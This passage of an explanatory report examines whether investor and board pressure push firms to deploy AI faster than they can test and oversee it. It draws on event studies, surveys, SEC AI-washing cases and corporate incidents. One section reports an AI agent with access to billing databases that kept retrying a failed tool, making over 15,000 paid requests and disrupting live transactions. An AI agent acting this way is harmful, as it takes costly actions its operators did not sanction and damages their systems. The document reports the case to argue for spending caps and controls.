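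There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. In February, most of the fall came on the 23rd, the day before Gong's main event date. If the window starts on the 24th, vendors lost only 0.9% and financial users gained 0.3%. Gong chose the 24th partly because it separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the result. Gong also compares banks with a handful of software companies instead of the whole market, which is unusual, so an abnormal return of −2.6% means that banks did worse than those companies. Since all sixteen financial firms were reacting to the same news on the same days, they provide much less independent evidence than sixteen separate announcements would. Gong presents the analysis as exploratory.

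Even so, a bank's chief executive could easily conclude that the bank needs something to say about AI before the next such day. A 2.6% fall takes about $280,000 off a stock award of $10.9 million, the median for chief executives in the S&P 500 sample that Batish reported. But Gong's study can't show that investors punish delay, or that an AI programme would have softened the fall, because he didn't compare banks that had deployed AI with banks that hadn't. He scored firms on how often their filings mentioned old technology, and that score had no clear effect. Investors may have marked down every bank with old systems, however much it was using AI.

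If managers do respond, they may well add an AI agent without replacing the old system that worried investors.

### Job cuts

Firms can also impress investors with AI by announcing job cuts. Yu and colleagues list five companies that cut jobs in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of them citing AI-related restructuring. Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs, Amazon 16,000, Dell 11,000 and Meta a little over 2,000. Block, a payments company that cut 4,000 jobs in February, comes closest to an ordinary firm. The other four are technology companies, some of which build AI themselves.

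There is little evidence on how share prices react to AI announcements. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) repeats a CBS News report that investors often respond well when executives present cuts as part of an AI strategy, but it studies social media posts, not share prices. A rise after such an announcement wouldn't by itself show that investors were rewarding AI, because they often like lower costs whatever the reason, and a company may release its results on the same day. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare these cuts with similar cuts at similar firms that didn't mention AI. Some of the cuts may not be about AI, since Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

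A reward for AI layoffs would matter more for oversight than a reward for a press release. If investors bid up the shares of Northmere, the invented insurer, when it lays off its clerks, they are, probably without knowing it, rewarding the loss of the staff it would fall back on if the AI failed.

### Allbirds and its precedents

Shares in Allbirds, which made wool sneakers and had no AI, rose 582% on the day it announced a move into AI. The company went public in 2021 and was briefly worth more than $4 billion, but its revenue fell from $298 million in 2022 to $152 million in 2025. By the evening of 14 April 2026 it was worth about $21 million, according to Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day*. The next day Allbirds announced that it would sell the shoe business, call itself NewBird AI, and rent out computing power for AI. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026)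 points out that it had no history in that business. The shares rose more than 600% during the day and closed at $16.99.

Allbirds' shares fell by more than 35% the following day, according to FashionUnited's *From shoe company to AI*, but were still at around four times their old price. Most of the gain was gone within weeks, according to Constantin's *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (2026). By June, the company had changed its name again, hired the former head of Denmark's AI supercomputer centre as chief executive, and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it still had no customers or data centres. The June news sent the shares up more than 50% in a morning before they slipped back.

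Share prices rose on similar announcements in earlier technology booms. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as the others. The gains did not reverse in the months that followed, but the study ended before internet shares crashed in 2000. In 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares rose 200% overnight. The SEC later opened an investigation.

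These cases show that investors will sometimes pay for a label, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary firms deploying AI. Allbirds had no AI system to test, so it couldn't have rushed one into use. It was also so small that its 582% rise added only about $120 million to its value, a sum that would lift a $10 billion retailer by 1.2%. Wahba notes that much larger companies, including Walmart and United Airlines, have been promoting their use of AI to please investors and that some have lifted their share prices. This is more relevant, but it is a journalist's observation and doesn't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to those companies.

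Shareholders who sold Allbirds on 15 April made large gains at the expense of those who bought from them. This is an extreme form of catering as Polk and Sapienza describe it.

### The turn in mood by November 2026

By the autumn, investors were harder to please. Between 6 and 12 November, Bank of America's monthly survey polled 169 fund managers around the world, who managed $461 billion between them, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). Another Eastmoney article, *美银基金经理调查：52%的受访者预计未来6个月将有AI超大规模厂商宣布削减资本开支* (2026), reports that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much. Stringham (2026), in the Newsweek opinion piece *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, gives the 38% as a net figure about AI, which would subtract the managers who thought companies were investing too little.

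Other answers were consistent with this. The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23% to 34% in a month, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. The percentage of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding less, fell from 37% to 12%, so managers still favoured technology, but less strongly than before.

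Most of this worry concerns hyperscalers, the companies that build the data centres on which AI runs. Just over half the managers expected at least one to announce a spending cut within six months, and Reuters linked the retreat from technology to fears of a slowdown in data-centre investment, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). A retailer that rents a model doesn't build data centres, and Yu and colleagues found hardly any relationship between AI adoption and capital spending, probably because most firms pay for AI out of running costs. A fund manager could therefore think that hyperscalers are spending far too much and still want every retailer to use the cheap computing power that results.

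The change in investor sentiment could still ease the pressure on ordinary firms. If investors no longer treat an AI launch as a sign of good management, they will punish a firm less for waiting, and a manager who cares only moderately about today's share price can build the controls before launching.

But investors who have stopped rewarding announcements may start asking for savings. Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies put AI to use, thinks investors are right to ask when the spending will pay off, and says too many AI budgets rest on press releases and fear of falling behind. He advises taking a month or two to find problems that AI could solve before spending more. Doing so would be healthy, though he sells this kind of help. He also says good security work is hard to publicise, because "success means nothing happened". Testing an AI agent is hard to publicise for the same reason.

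Yu and colleagues found that ordinary firms in the pilot stage had net profit margins nearly 3 percentage points lower than when they had no AI. Margins were about 13 points higher at the deepest level of adoption, but very few ordinary firms have reached it, and those that did may have been the ones with the most to gain. Most banks, insurers and retailers are therefore at the stage where AI costs more than it brings in, which is a bad time for investors to ask for quick returns. A manager who needs to show a profit from AI this year can drop the project, or rush it into production and spend less on whatever investors don't see.

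In Stein's model, suppose the manager's weight on today's price is 0.15, shareholders require a return of 10%, and an extra dollar of earnings now raises investors' forecast for each later year by 50 cents. The manager will then give up at most $2.26 next year for that dollar. Skipping the retailer's controls would cost $2.50, so the manager keeps them. If investors come to read AI savings as proof that the whole strategy works, the 50 cents might become 70. The manager would then give up as much as $2.65, and so would skip the controls.

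The two effects probably fall on different firms. A retailer that hasn't launched its agent may find it easier to wait now than it would have in April. One that launched early and told investors to expect savings has to deliver them, and the testers' salaries are among the easiest costs to cut.

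## Does market pressure change what firms deploy, or only what they say?

A firm can satisfy investors who ask for AI in several ways. Its chief executive can talk about AI on the earnings call, which costs almost nothing. The firm can spend money on AI, for example by buying 20,000 software licences that hardly anyone uses. Or it can deploy a system that does real work, such as an agent that issues refunds. Only deployment takes up the time of the people who test and monitor AI. A firm that only talks about AI may be misleading its shareholders, but it isn't deploying AI faster than it can oversee it.

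### What executives say on earnings calls

Executives talk about AI more than they used to. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (31 July 2026) examined about 490,000 earnings-call transcripts from 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025. It searched for sentences with words related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and used a language model to identify which were about AI. In the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 1.5% of the sentences about productivity concerned AI. Three years later the figure was 15.6%, according to Monsanto's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

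Most of this talk is about the future. About 95% of the sentences about AI described gains that executives expected, compared with about 74% of the other sentences about productivity. Executives were also more positive about AI, describing productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). But CIO Dive reports that US productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment.

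Goldman Sachs found that S&P 500 companies also discussed AI more often than they quantified its effects. According to Fortune (2026), a record 70% of management teams discussed AI on their quarterly calls, and 54% linked it to productivity or efficiency. Only 10% gave a figure for AI's effect in a particular use, and 1% gave one for its effect on earnings.

We would expect to see this if executives were talking to please investors, but also if they were honest and the change was slow and still at an early stage. Serdar Ozkan, one of the St. Louis economists, told Lichtenberg that factories took several decades to reorganise around electricity before the gains showed up in the data. An executive who expects savings in three years can use the same sentence as one who expects none and only wants a good question-and-answer session. Private companies don't hold earnings calls, so nobody can check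 whether their managers are talking about AI just as much among themselves.

### AI washing

AI washing means overstating a company's use of AI to investors or customers. The SEC brought its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, both against investment advisers (SEC 2024). It later charged a restaurant-technology company (SEC 2025), and on 26 August 2026 it announced a case against a start-up (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reviews two more cases, against the former heads of Kubient and Nate.

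| Company and date of the SEC case | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI learned from clients' data to pick investments | It had no such AI | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, September 2024 | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and received a year and a day in prison |
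| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its own AI took drive-through orders without human help | A third party ran the AI in the early units; in later ones, people had to step in on the vast majority of orders | No penalty, because it cooperated and fixed the problem |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its shopping app completed purchases by AI without human intervention | The automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder pleaded not guilty to criminal charges |
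| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Revenue would reach as much as $250 million by 2024, and customers were on a waiting list | Its marketplace was never commercially viable, and the list did not exist | Founder agreed to a $50,000 penalty and to repay $50,000 plus interest, subject to court approval |

The table is incomplete. For example, Seward & Kissel (2024), another law firm, describes a settlement with an adviser that allegedly exaggerated its use of AI in automated trading. The table also contains no large bank, retailer or manufacturer. Presto, Kubient, Nate and GenesisAI were all selling an AI product. The two advisers in the table are closer to ordinary firms, but they were misleading clients about a service, which was unrelated to their share prices.

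Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related shareholder class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 16 in all of 2025 and up from seven in 2023. Only two were purely about a company's use of AI, and most of the rest concerned AI developers, data centres or hardware.

So either ordinary firms exaggerate less than start-ups do, or they exaggerate in ways that are hard to punish. The second explanation is plausible because US law protects listed companies from many shareholder lawsuits over forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, and nearly everything executives say about AI and productivity is a forecast. "We expect AI to transform our claims process" is much harder to prove false than "Our AI handles most drive-through orders."

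The SEC may be getting more interested in what AI companies tell investors. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was looking at these statements, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. Reuters named no companies. SEC staff, interpreting existing requirements, had already said in June 2024 that a company needs a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects.

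A company engaged in AI washing may have more human oversight than it admits. Presto's system had people stepping in on most orders, which is more supervision than most chatbots get. The danger comes when a company tries to make an exaggerated claim true. Prosecutors allege something similar at Nate, whose founder, Albert Saniger, had told investors that the app was not a "bot". When the contractors couldn't keep up, he allegedly had his team build bots to help them. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first AI-disclosure case to head towards trial.

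A retailer could end up in the same position without intending to deceive anyone. If its chief executive has told analysts that an AI agent handles most refunds, and it handles only a tenth of them, the company can either correct the statement, and probably see its shares fall, or widen the agent's permissions until the statement is true. Stricter enforcement against AI washing would make both options more attractive than leaving the false statement in place, but nothing in the disclosure rules encourages managers to choose the correction.

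### Spending and actual use

Aakash Kalyani, another of the St. Louis economists, told Lichtenberg that the team trusts "what people do, not what they say". Companies that speak positively about AI have also raised their research spending and capital investment, a link the team did not find when it looked in 2024.

The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that the growth in listed companies' capital and research spending came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This is good evidence that the talk isn't all empty, but it reveals little about ordinary firms. According to Lichtenberg, the growth was concentrated among technology firms building AI infrastructure. A retailer that rents its model would barely show up in these figures. The link also doesn't show that investors caused the spending, because a company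 with good prospects for AI has reason both to talk about it and to invest in it.

Actual use looks more modest. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) covers firms in Arkansas and parts of six other states. Most reported experimental or limited use. Firms that hadn't adopted AI cited a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure, or said they had no business need for it. Shareholder pressure can't quickly remove most of these obstacles. But many firms in a regional survey are unlisted, so their cautious answers don't show that optimistic listed companies are exaggerating.

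### Pressure from the board

Investors' wishes could reach a chief executive most directly through the board, and many chief executives do feel pressed. In March 2026 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) reports that 61% of the chief executives agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation. One chief executive, asked what they wanted from their board, wrote "be more cautious and deliberate". A director, asked the same about chief executives, wanted them to push the organisation "to be more aggressive in looking for opportunities".

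BCG also asked how much of a chief executive's performance evaluation depends on consistently hitting targets for the return on AI. Chief executives put it at 35% and directors at 27%. The chief executives' estimate probably affects their behavior more, since people respond to the evaluation they expect. Both figures are large given that, by Goldman's count, 99% of S&P 500 management teams did not quantify AI's effect on earnings.

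This is weak evidence of capital market pressure, because 76% of BCG's respondents came from private companies. A private-equity owner can be very demanding, but private companies have no share price for analysts to push down. Roughly 150 respondents came from public companies. If their boards were pushing much harder than the others, that would suggest the stock market matters, but BCG's published results don't separate the two groups. The survey suggests that boards hurry chief executives whether or not the company is listed. Competition for customers, or fashion, could explain that at least as well as pressure from shareholders.

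BCG also suggests that directors who understand AI less are in more of a hurry because they fear missing out. It reports that 80% of the directors who were uncertain of their AI knowledge thought the company's pace was too slow or inconsistent. The finding may be right, but that group seems to have made up about 2% of the directors, so the 80% would be four people out of five, which is too few to rely on. BCG also reports that frustration with the pace was highest among directors with a more permissive view of governance. This is more relevant to oversight, and it would be useful to know how many directors were in that group.

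The chief executives may also be wrong. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the survey can't distinguish a reckless board from a chief executive stuck in old habits. This is the quiet-life problem again, since a manager who dreads the upheaval will also describe the board as rushing. BCG advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that chief executives and boards need help to agree about it, though the finding doesn't flatter clients who want to go faster.

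### Fear of losing the job

Two other surveys in 2026 suggest that many chief executives see failure with AI as a threat to their own jobs. BCG's annual AI Radar survey polled 640 chief executives and 2,360 other leaders, mostly at companies with revenue above $500 million. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, by BCG partner Apotheker, reports that half of the chief executives thought their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026. HCAMag's *CEOs wary of losing work due to failed AI adoption, report finds* describes a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, in which 80% thought their job was at risk if AI failed by 2026 and 62% said their board was pressing for measurable results. Dataiku sells AI software, so it has an interest in these findings.

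Chief executives seem to have less time to prove themselves. HCAMag cites figures from the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates showing that departing chief executives had served 7.1 years on average in 2025, down from 8.3 in 2021. But the figures cover all departures, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

Even if the fear is real, it could speed up or delay deployment, because a chief executive who expects to be fired for having no AI will hurry, while one who expects to be fired after an AI disaster will want the controls first. The hypothetical retailer's $200 million refund fraud would be such a disaster, and it would hurt the chief executive far more than a temporary markdown would. "If AI fails" could mean a disaster, disappointing savings, or a project that never got started. More than half of the AI Radar respondents who weren't chief executives thought the chief executive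 or board should resign if a poor AI strategy lost the company market share. That fear is about customers and competitors, so a family-owned firm could share it.

The AI Radar survey also contains the best evidence that managers can resist the pressure to deploy AI. Apotheker reports that 60% of chief executives said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. Some may have said this because it sounds responsible, and the survey doesn't show whether those who did slow down slowed down enough.

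### Older evidence that markets change decisions

It is hard to infer the effects of market pressure from surveys, which record what people feel. Economists have better methods for measuring such effects, which they developed to study other corporate decisions.

One approach is to compare listed companies with private ones that look similar in the data, as Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist did in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*. They assumed that private companies with few owners face less short-term pressure. Their database covered about 300,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011, according to *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist. Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was especially wide in industries where share prices react most to earnings news.

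This last result is the most persuasive. Listed and private companies differ in many ways that databases don't record, such as their owners' ambitions, and any of these could explain a general gap in investment. It is harder to see why these differences would widen the gap in exactly the industries where a disappointing quarter hurts the share price most.

Another method is to study companies whose exposure to the market changed by accident. Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would be misleading, because analysts choose whom to follow. In *The dark side of analyst coverage*, He and Tian (2013) therefore used outside events that changed how many analysts covered a company. The standard example is a brokerage that closes or merges and drops some of its coverage for reasons unrelated to the companies it covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies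 losing an analyst this way go from 10 patents a year to 12, while similar companies that lose none go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of losing the analyst is one extra patent a year. He and Tian found that companies with more analysts produced fewer patents and that those patents had less impact, and they concluded that analysts caused this. But patents are only one measure of innovation, and a company that stops inventing may instead buy start-ups that invent.

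*Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2025) found the opposite in China. When companies lost analysts through brokerage mergers and closures, the quantity, quality and efficiency of their innovation fell. The effect came from losing analysts who wrote about innovation. This may be the more useful result for AI, because it suggests that the effect of coverage depends on what analysts ask about. Analysts who ask every quarter about AI launches but never about testing would encourage the launches.

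Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that companies' investment grew more slowly when the chief executive had a lot of shares about to vest, meaning that the executive would soon be free to sell them. This is what one would expect from a manager who wants good earnings before selling. Vesting dates mostly follow from grants made years earlier, so they have little to do with a company's current prospects.

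Together these studies indicate that market pressure changes real spending, at least in some places, and not only what managers say. But in the American studies it mostly leads firms to cut back on activities that cost money now and pay off later. Testing an AI agent fits that description better than launching one on a rented model does. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that pressure weakens controls than the claim that it speeds up launches. Both would have to be true for market pressure to make firms deploy AI faster than they can oversee it in the way critics fear. All of these studies also examine ordinary investment and patents, not AI.

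### A comparison that would settle the matter

The same methods would work for AI if researchers could measure both launches and controls. They could compare listed retailers with closely held ones of the same size and with the same kinds of customers, which face the same competition without pressure from a share price. Suppose the listed retailers each launch 12 AI agents in a year and the closely held ones launch eight. If the listed retailers each employ six testers and the closely held ones four, capital market pressure may have sped up deployment, but oversight has kept pace. If both employ four, the listed retailers have one tester for every three agents instead of one for every two, as we would expect if market pressure leads firms to deploy AI before they can oversee it. Because the two kinds of firm also differ in other ways, researchers would need to check whether the gap widens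 where share prices react most to earnings news, or shortly before a chief executive's shares vest. They would probably have to get both counts from the firms, because published accounts don't include them.

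## How far has deployment outrun oversight?

The gap at any one firm can be calculated from those two counts and the time a review takes. For example, a firm might add 40 AI systems a month and have six reviewers who each work 20 days a month. If a review takes one reviewer five days, the team clears 24 systems a month. The backlog then grows by 16 a month and reaches 192 in a year. A system that joins the queue at that point will wait eight months.

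The insurer AXA started with about 400 AI use cases before it narrowed its focus, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Close to zero'*.

The backlog is dangerous only if the firm launches systems before reviewing them. If every system has to wait for review, the 192 are merely delayed, but if the firm launches at once, 192 of its 480 live systems have never been reviewed. To avoid both outcomes, a manager can tell the reviewers to spend three days on each system instead of five. They then clear 40 a month and the backlog disappears, but the reviews are shorter, so having no backlog doesn't necessarily mean a firm has good oversight.

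### Sorting by risk, and updates from suppliers

Most systems don't need five days. Suppose 24 of the 40 are low-risk tools, such as meeting transcribers, and need half a day each. Another 12 carry medium risk and need four days each. The last four can move money or change customers' records and need 12 days each. The total is 108 of the 120 days available, so the same six people can keep up, and the four most dangerous systems get more than twice as much attention as before.

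This works only if the firm sorts its systems correctly and reassesses a tool's risk when it gains new permissions. The workload can also grow without any increase in launches. If the firm turns to AI agents, so that eight of the 40 systems are high-risk, 12 medium and 20 low, review takes 154 days, 34 more than the reviewers have.

Updates are harder to deal with, because a review covers only the version the reviewers tested. Suppose suppliers change every system twice a year, and each change calls for a new five-day review. A review then stays current for at most six months, so a firm that completes 24 a month can never have more than 144 current reviews. By the end of the first year, at least 336 of its 480 systems lack a current review, compared with 192 if the systems never changed. If suppliers update every quarter, the firm can have at most 72 current reviews.

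The firm that sorts its systems by risk also runs short of review time. Suppose it rechecks only the high-risk systems after an update and spends four days on each. The first four come due in the seventh month and take 16 days, but the reviewers have only 12 to spare. If automated tests cut a recheck to one day, the reviewers can keep up until the 25th month. A firm still has to do this work for systems it buys. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses at UK financial firms, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

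### What executives report

Firms seldom publish these numbers, so most of the evidence is what executives report in surveys. Deloitte surveyed finance chiefs in the second quarter of 2026. CIO Dive reports an IBM survey of technology chiefs, and the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports a survey of business leaders by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) draws on its annual survey of chief executives.

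| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 200 finance chiefs at North American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | 59% cited balancing pressure to deploy AI quickly with managing its risks as the biggest challenge in developing an effective company-wide framework for AI governance |
| IBM, with Oxford Economics | 2,000 senior technology executives | 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track |
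| Grant Thornton | Nearly 1,000 business leaders | 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days |
| PwC | Chief executives around the world | 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk |

All four sponsors sell services or software that would help a worried executive, and they choose which results to headline. Deloitte stresses that 53.5% of the finance chiefs it surveyed felt only somewhat confident in their AI governance. Another 43% felt confident, so Deloitte could as easily have reported that 96.5% were at least somewhat confident. Grant Thornton's 78% includes leaders who were fairly but not strongly confident of passing the audit.

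IBM's question comes closest to measuring the backlog, because untracked systems never join the queue. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers also said they were accountable for AI systems that they didn't fully control. But the 70% is a share of executives, so an executive whose firm has one untracked chatbot counts the same as one whose firm has 300 untracked agents.

Deloitte's question comes closest to measuring market pressure, but it doesn't establish who applies the pressure or whether speed or caution usually wins. In IBM's survey, four in five technology executives felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the company with AI, and only 11% felt prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy over the next year. Most chief executives in BCG's survey thought their boards were rushing. The survey results don't show that shareholders are pressing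 boards, though that is a natural inference.

Deloitte also asked who was responsible for AI governance. A third of the finance chiefs named the head of information security, 19% named themselves and 12% named the chief executive. Only one in 200 named the chief risk officer. Finance chiefs may overrate their own role. Still, at roughly one firm in five, the person in charge of AI controls also seems to present the quarterly results to analysts, which creates a conflict of interest if spending on controls would hurt those results.

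### Official statistics

Governments have less commercial interest in what such surveys find. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissions a yearly survey of a representative sample of UK organisations, most recently carried out between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of these businesses had cyber security practices to manage its risks. Another third of them had no plans to introduce any, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

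These figures probably overstate the gap, because they include businesses that are only considering AI and have nothing to protect yet. If half the group were only considering AI and had no practices, 48% of the rest would have them. The question also covered only cyber security, so a business that tests its chatbot for wrong answers but not for hacking would count as having no practices.

Most British businesses are small and have no listed shares, so if many of them adopt AI without controls, analysts and activist investors can't be the reason. A shortage of time, money and expertise is more likely. Large companies do better on related measures. For example, about 48% of them review the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 15% of all businesses. But this comparison doesn't isolate market pressure either, because large firms are more likely to have both shareholders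 and security staff.

Oversight is growing as well. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics and officials in 92 countries, and nearly twice as many as a year earlier said they had processes for assessing the security of AI tools, according to the accountancy magazine AB. But a firm can have such a process even if one person does all the assessments and has a six-month backlog.

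Financial firms are a better place to look for the number of systems. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024, up from 58% in 2022. The regulators scheduled another survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). It would be very useful if they asked how many live systems have had an independent review, since regulators are better placed than consultants to get an honest answer.

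### Starbucks and the miscounted milk

In September 2025 Starbucks gave its North American stores an app that counted milk and syrup when a worker held a tablet up to the shelf. The app confused similar kinds of milk and missed some items. Starbucks' launch video showed it failing to recognise a bottle of peppermint syrup, according to Cunningham, a Reuters reporter. In May 2026 Starbucks dropped the app and told its staff to count milk the way they counted everything else.

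*Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a shift supervisor who thought the app "got less accurate over time". He said its mistakes fed into the store's orders, so a store might not get enough of an item it was short of. Other baristas praised the app, and Starbucks had told Reuters in February that it was improving product availability.

Starbucks had tested the app for years, so a lack of testing doesn't obviously explain the miscounts. The company was slow to correct the problem, keeping the app in use for another three months after Reuters reported the miscounts in February. Neither account gives a cost. Dropping the app was easy because the people who used to count the milk still worked there.

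Starbucks' operating margin in North America had fallen from 18% to 9.9% in two years, and Cunningham writes that investors were pressing the chief executive, Brian Niccol, to improve profits. In April 2026, two months after Reuters reported that the app couldn't count properly, analysts at the research firm Morningstar listed AI inventory tracking among their reasons to expect better margins in the long run. The analysts may have expected the app to improve, but it was about to be scrapped.

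None of this shows that Niccol launched the app because of investors. He blamed product shortages for lost sales, and a family-owned coffee chain would want to fix shortages too. Santiago Gallino, a Wharton professor, told Rogelberg that many retailers feel pressure to say they are doing AI projects before they are ready to show returns. That sounds right, but he was speaking about retailers in general, and the pressure can also come from competitors.

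### Pizza Hut and Ford

A Pizza Hut operator says it paid for the mistakes of an AI system that another firm chose. Yum Brands, which owns Pizza Hut, bought the kitchen-software company Dragontail in 2021. In May 2026 Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs more than 110 of the chain's restaurants, sued Pizza Hut for $100 million over the AI system, which Chaac had to use.

Chaac alleges that the system, together with a national DoorDash contract, let delivery drivers see what was happening in its kitchens. Drivers could then wait to collect several orders at once, or skip orders with small tips, while finished pizzas sat for up to 15 minutes. Chaac says it delivered more than 90% of its pizzas within 30 minutes before the change (Rogelberg, 2026, *Pizza Hut franchisee claims $100 million losses from 'cascading operational breakdowns'*). It also alleges that Pizza Hut didn't train operators properly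 and neglected requests for support.

If the allegations are true, Pizza Hut failed to check how people outside the company would use the information. Testing the accuracy of the software's cooking-time predictions would have missed this. But no court has ruled on the claims, and Pizza Hut's sales were weak elsewhere too, so some of Chaac's losses may have other causes. Yum's executives had promoted the system's benefits since buying it, according to Restaurant Business' *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech*. Praising a system in public makes it harder for a company to withdraw, though that doesn't mean investors asked for the system.

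Ford would be the most expensive example if AI caused its recalls, but that is doubtful. The carmaker relied increasingly on automated quality systems, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. Over three years it hired 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough, according to Retail Gazette's *Ford rehires veteran engineers as AI quality systems disappoint* (2026).

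However, recalls have many causes, and Ford still uses the AI. Its camera system checks hose and electrical connections at 33 plants, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The title of an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), attributes the recalls to AI, but the OECD's assessment of one of the underlying news stories found no sign that the AI had malfunctioned or caused harm.

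Ford clearly lacked enough people who could tell when the tools were wrong. The new engineers run mandatory weekly design reviews and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the J.D. Power survey of initial quality, and it credits the engineers as well as the AI. These accounts don't connect the original mistake to investors.

### A small loss, and some hasty job cuts

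The clearest case of a missing control involved no attacker and cost only about $50,000. A global financial-services company assigned an AI agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. When the tool it used to handle a corrupted entry failed, the agent kept trying, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

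This account comes from *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post for an AI vendor that summarises a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the story or find out why it launched the agent. The lesson about controls is still plausible. Each request cost a little over $3, so a hard limit of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 requests, while a weekly review of sampled decisions would have come far too late.

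Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different mistake by counting on AI to replace people before they knew how much work those people did. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was promising that customers could always reach a human, and he admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", according to Fortune (2025). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this emphasis on cost when a firm can measure the savings on a task more easily than its quality.

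Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 and called the cuts an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). The bank is large and listed, but that doesn't show that shareholders demanded the cuts. Information Age also describes a survey by the recruiter Robert Half, in which just under a third of the US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. Recruiters profit from rehiring, so the true share may be lower. One of the most common reasons for rehiring was that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than the managers had expected.

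### Are most firms too slow?

Many people who advise companies think the real problem is that firms barely use AI. In October 2026 Marc Warner, the technology chief of the consulting firm Accenture, said the number of large business or government processes that AI had truly reinvented was "basically close to zero", Lichtenberg reports. Warner said most companies use AI at the edges of the business, for marketing, meeting notes and transcription, because changing the core is risky. Accenture sells help with such changes and sponsored the event where he spoke.

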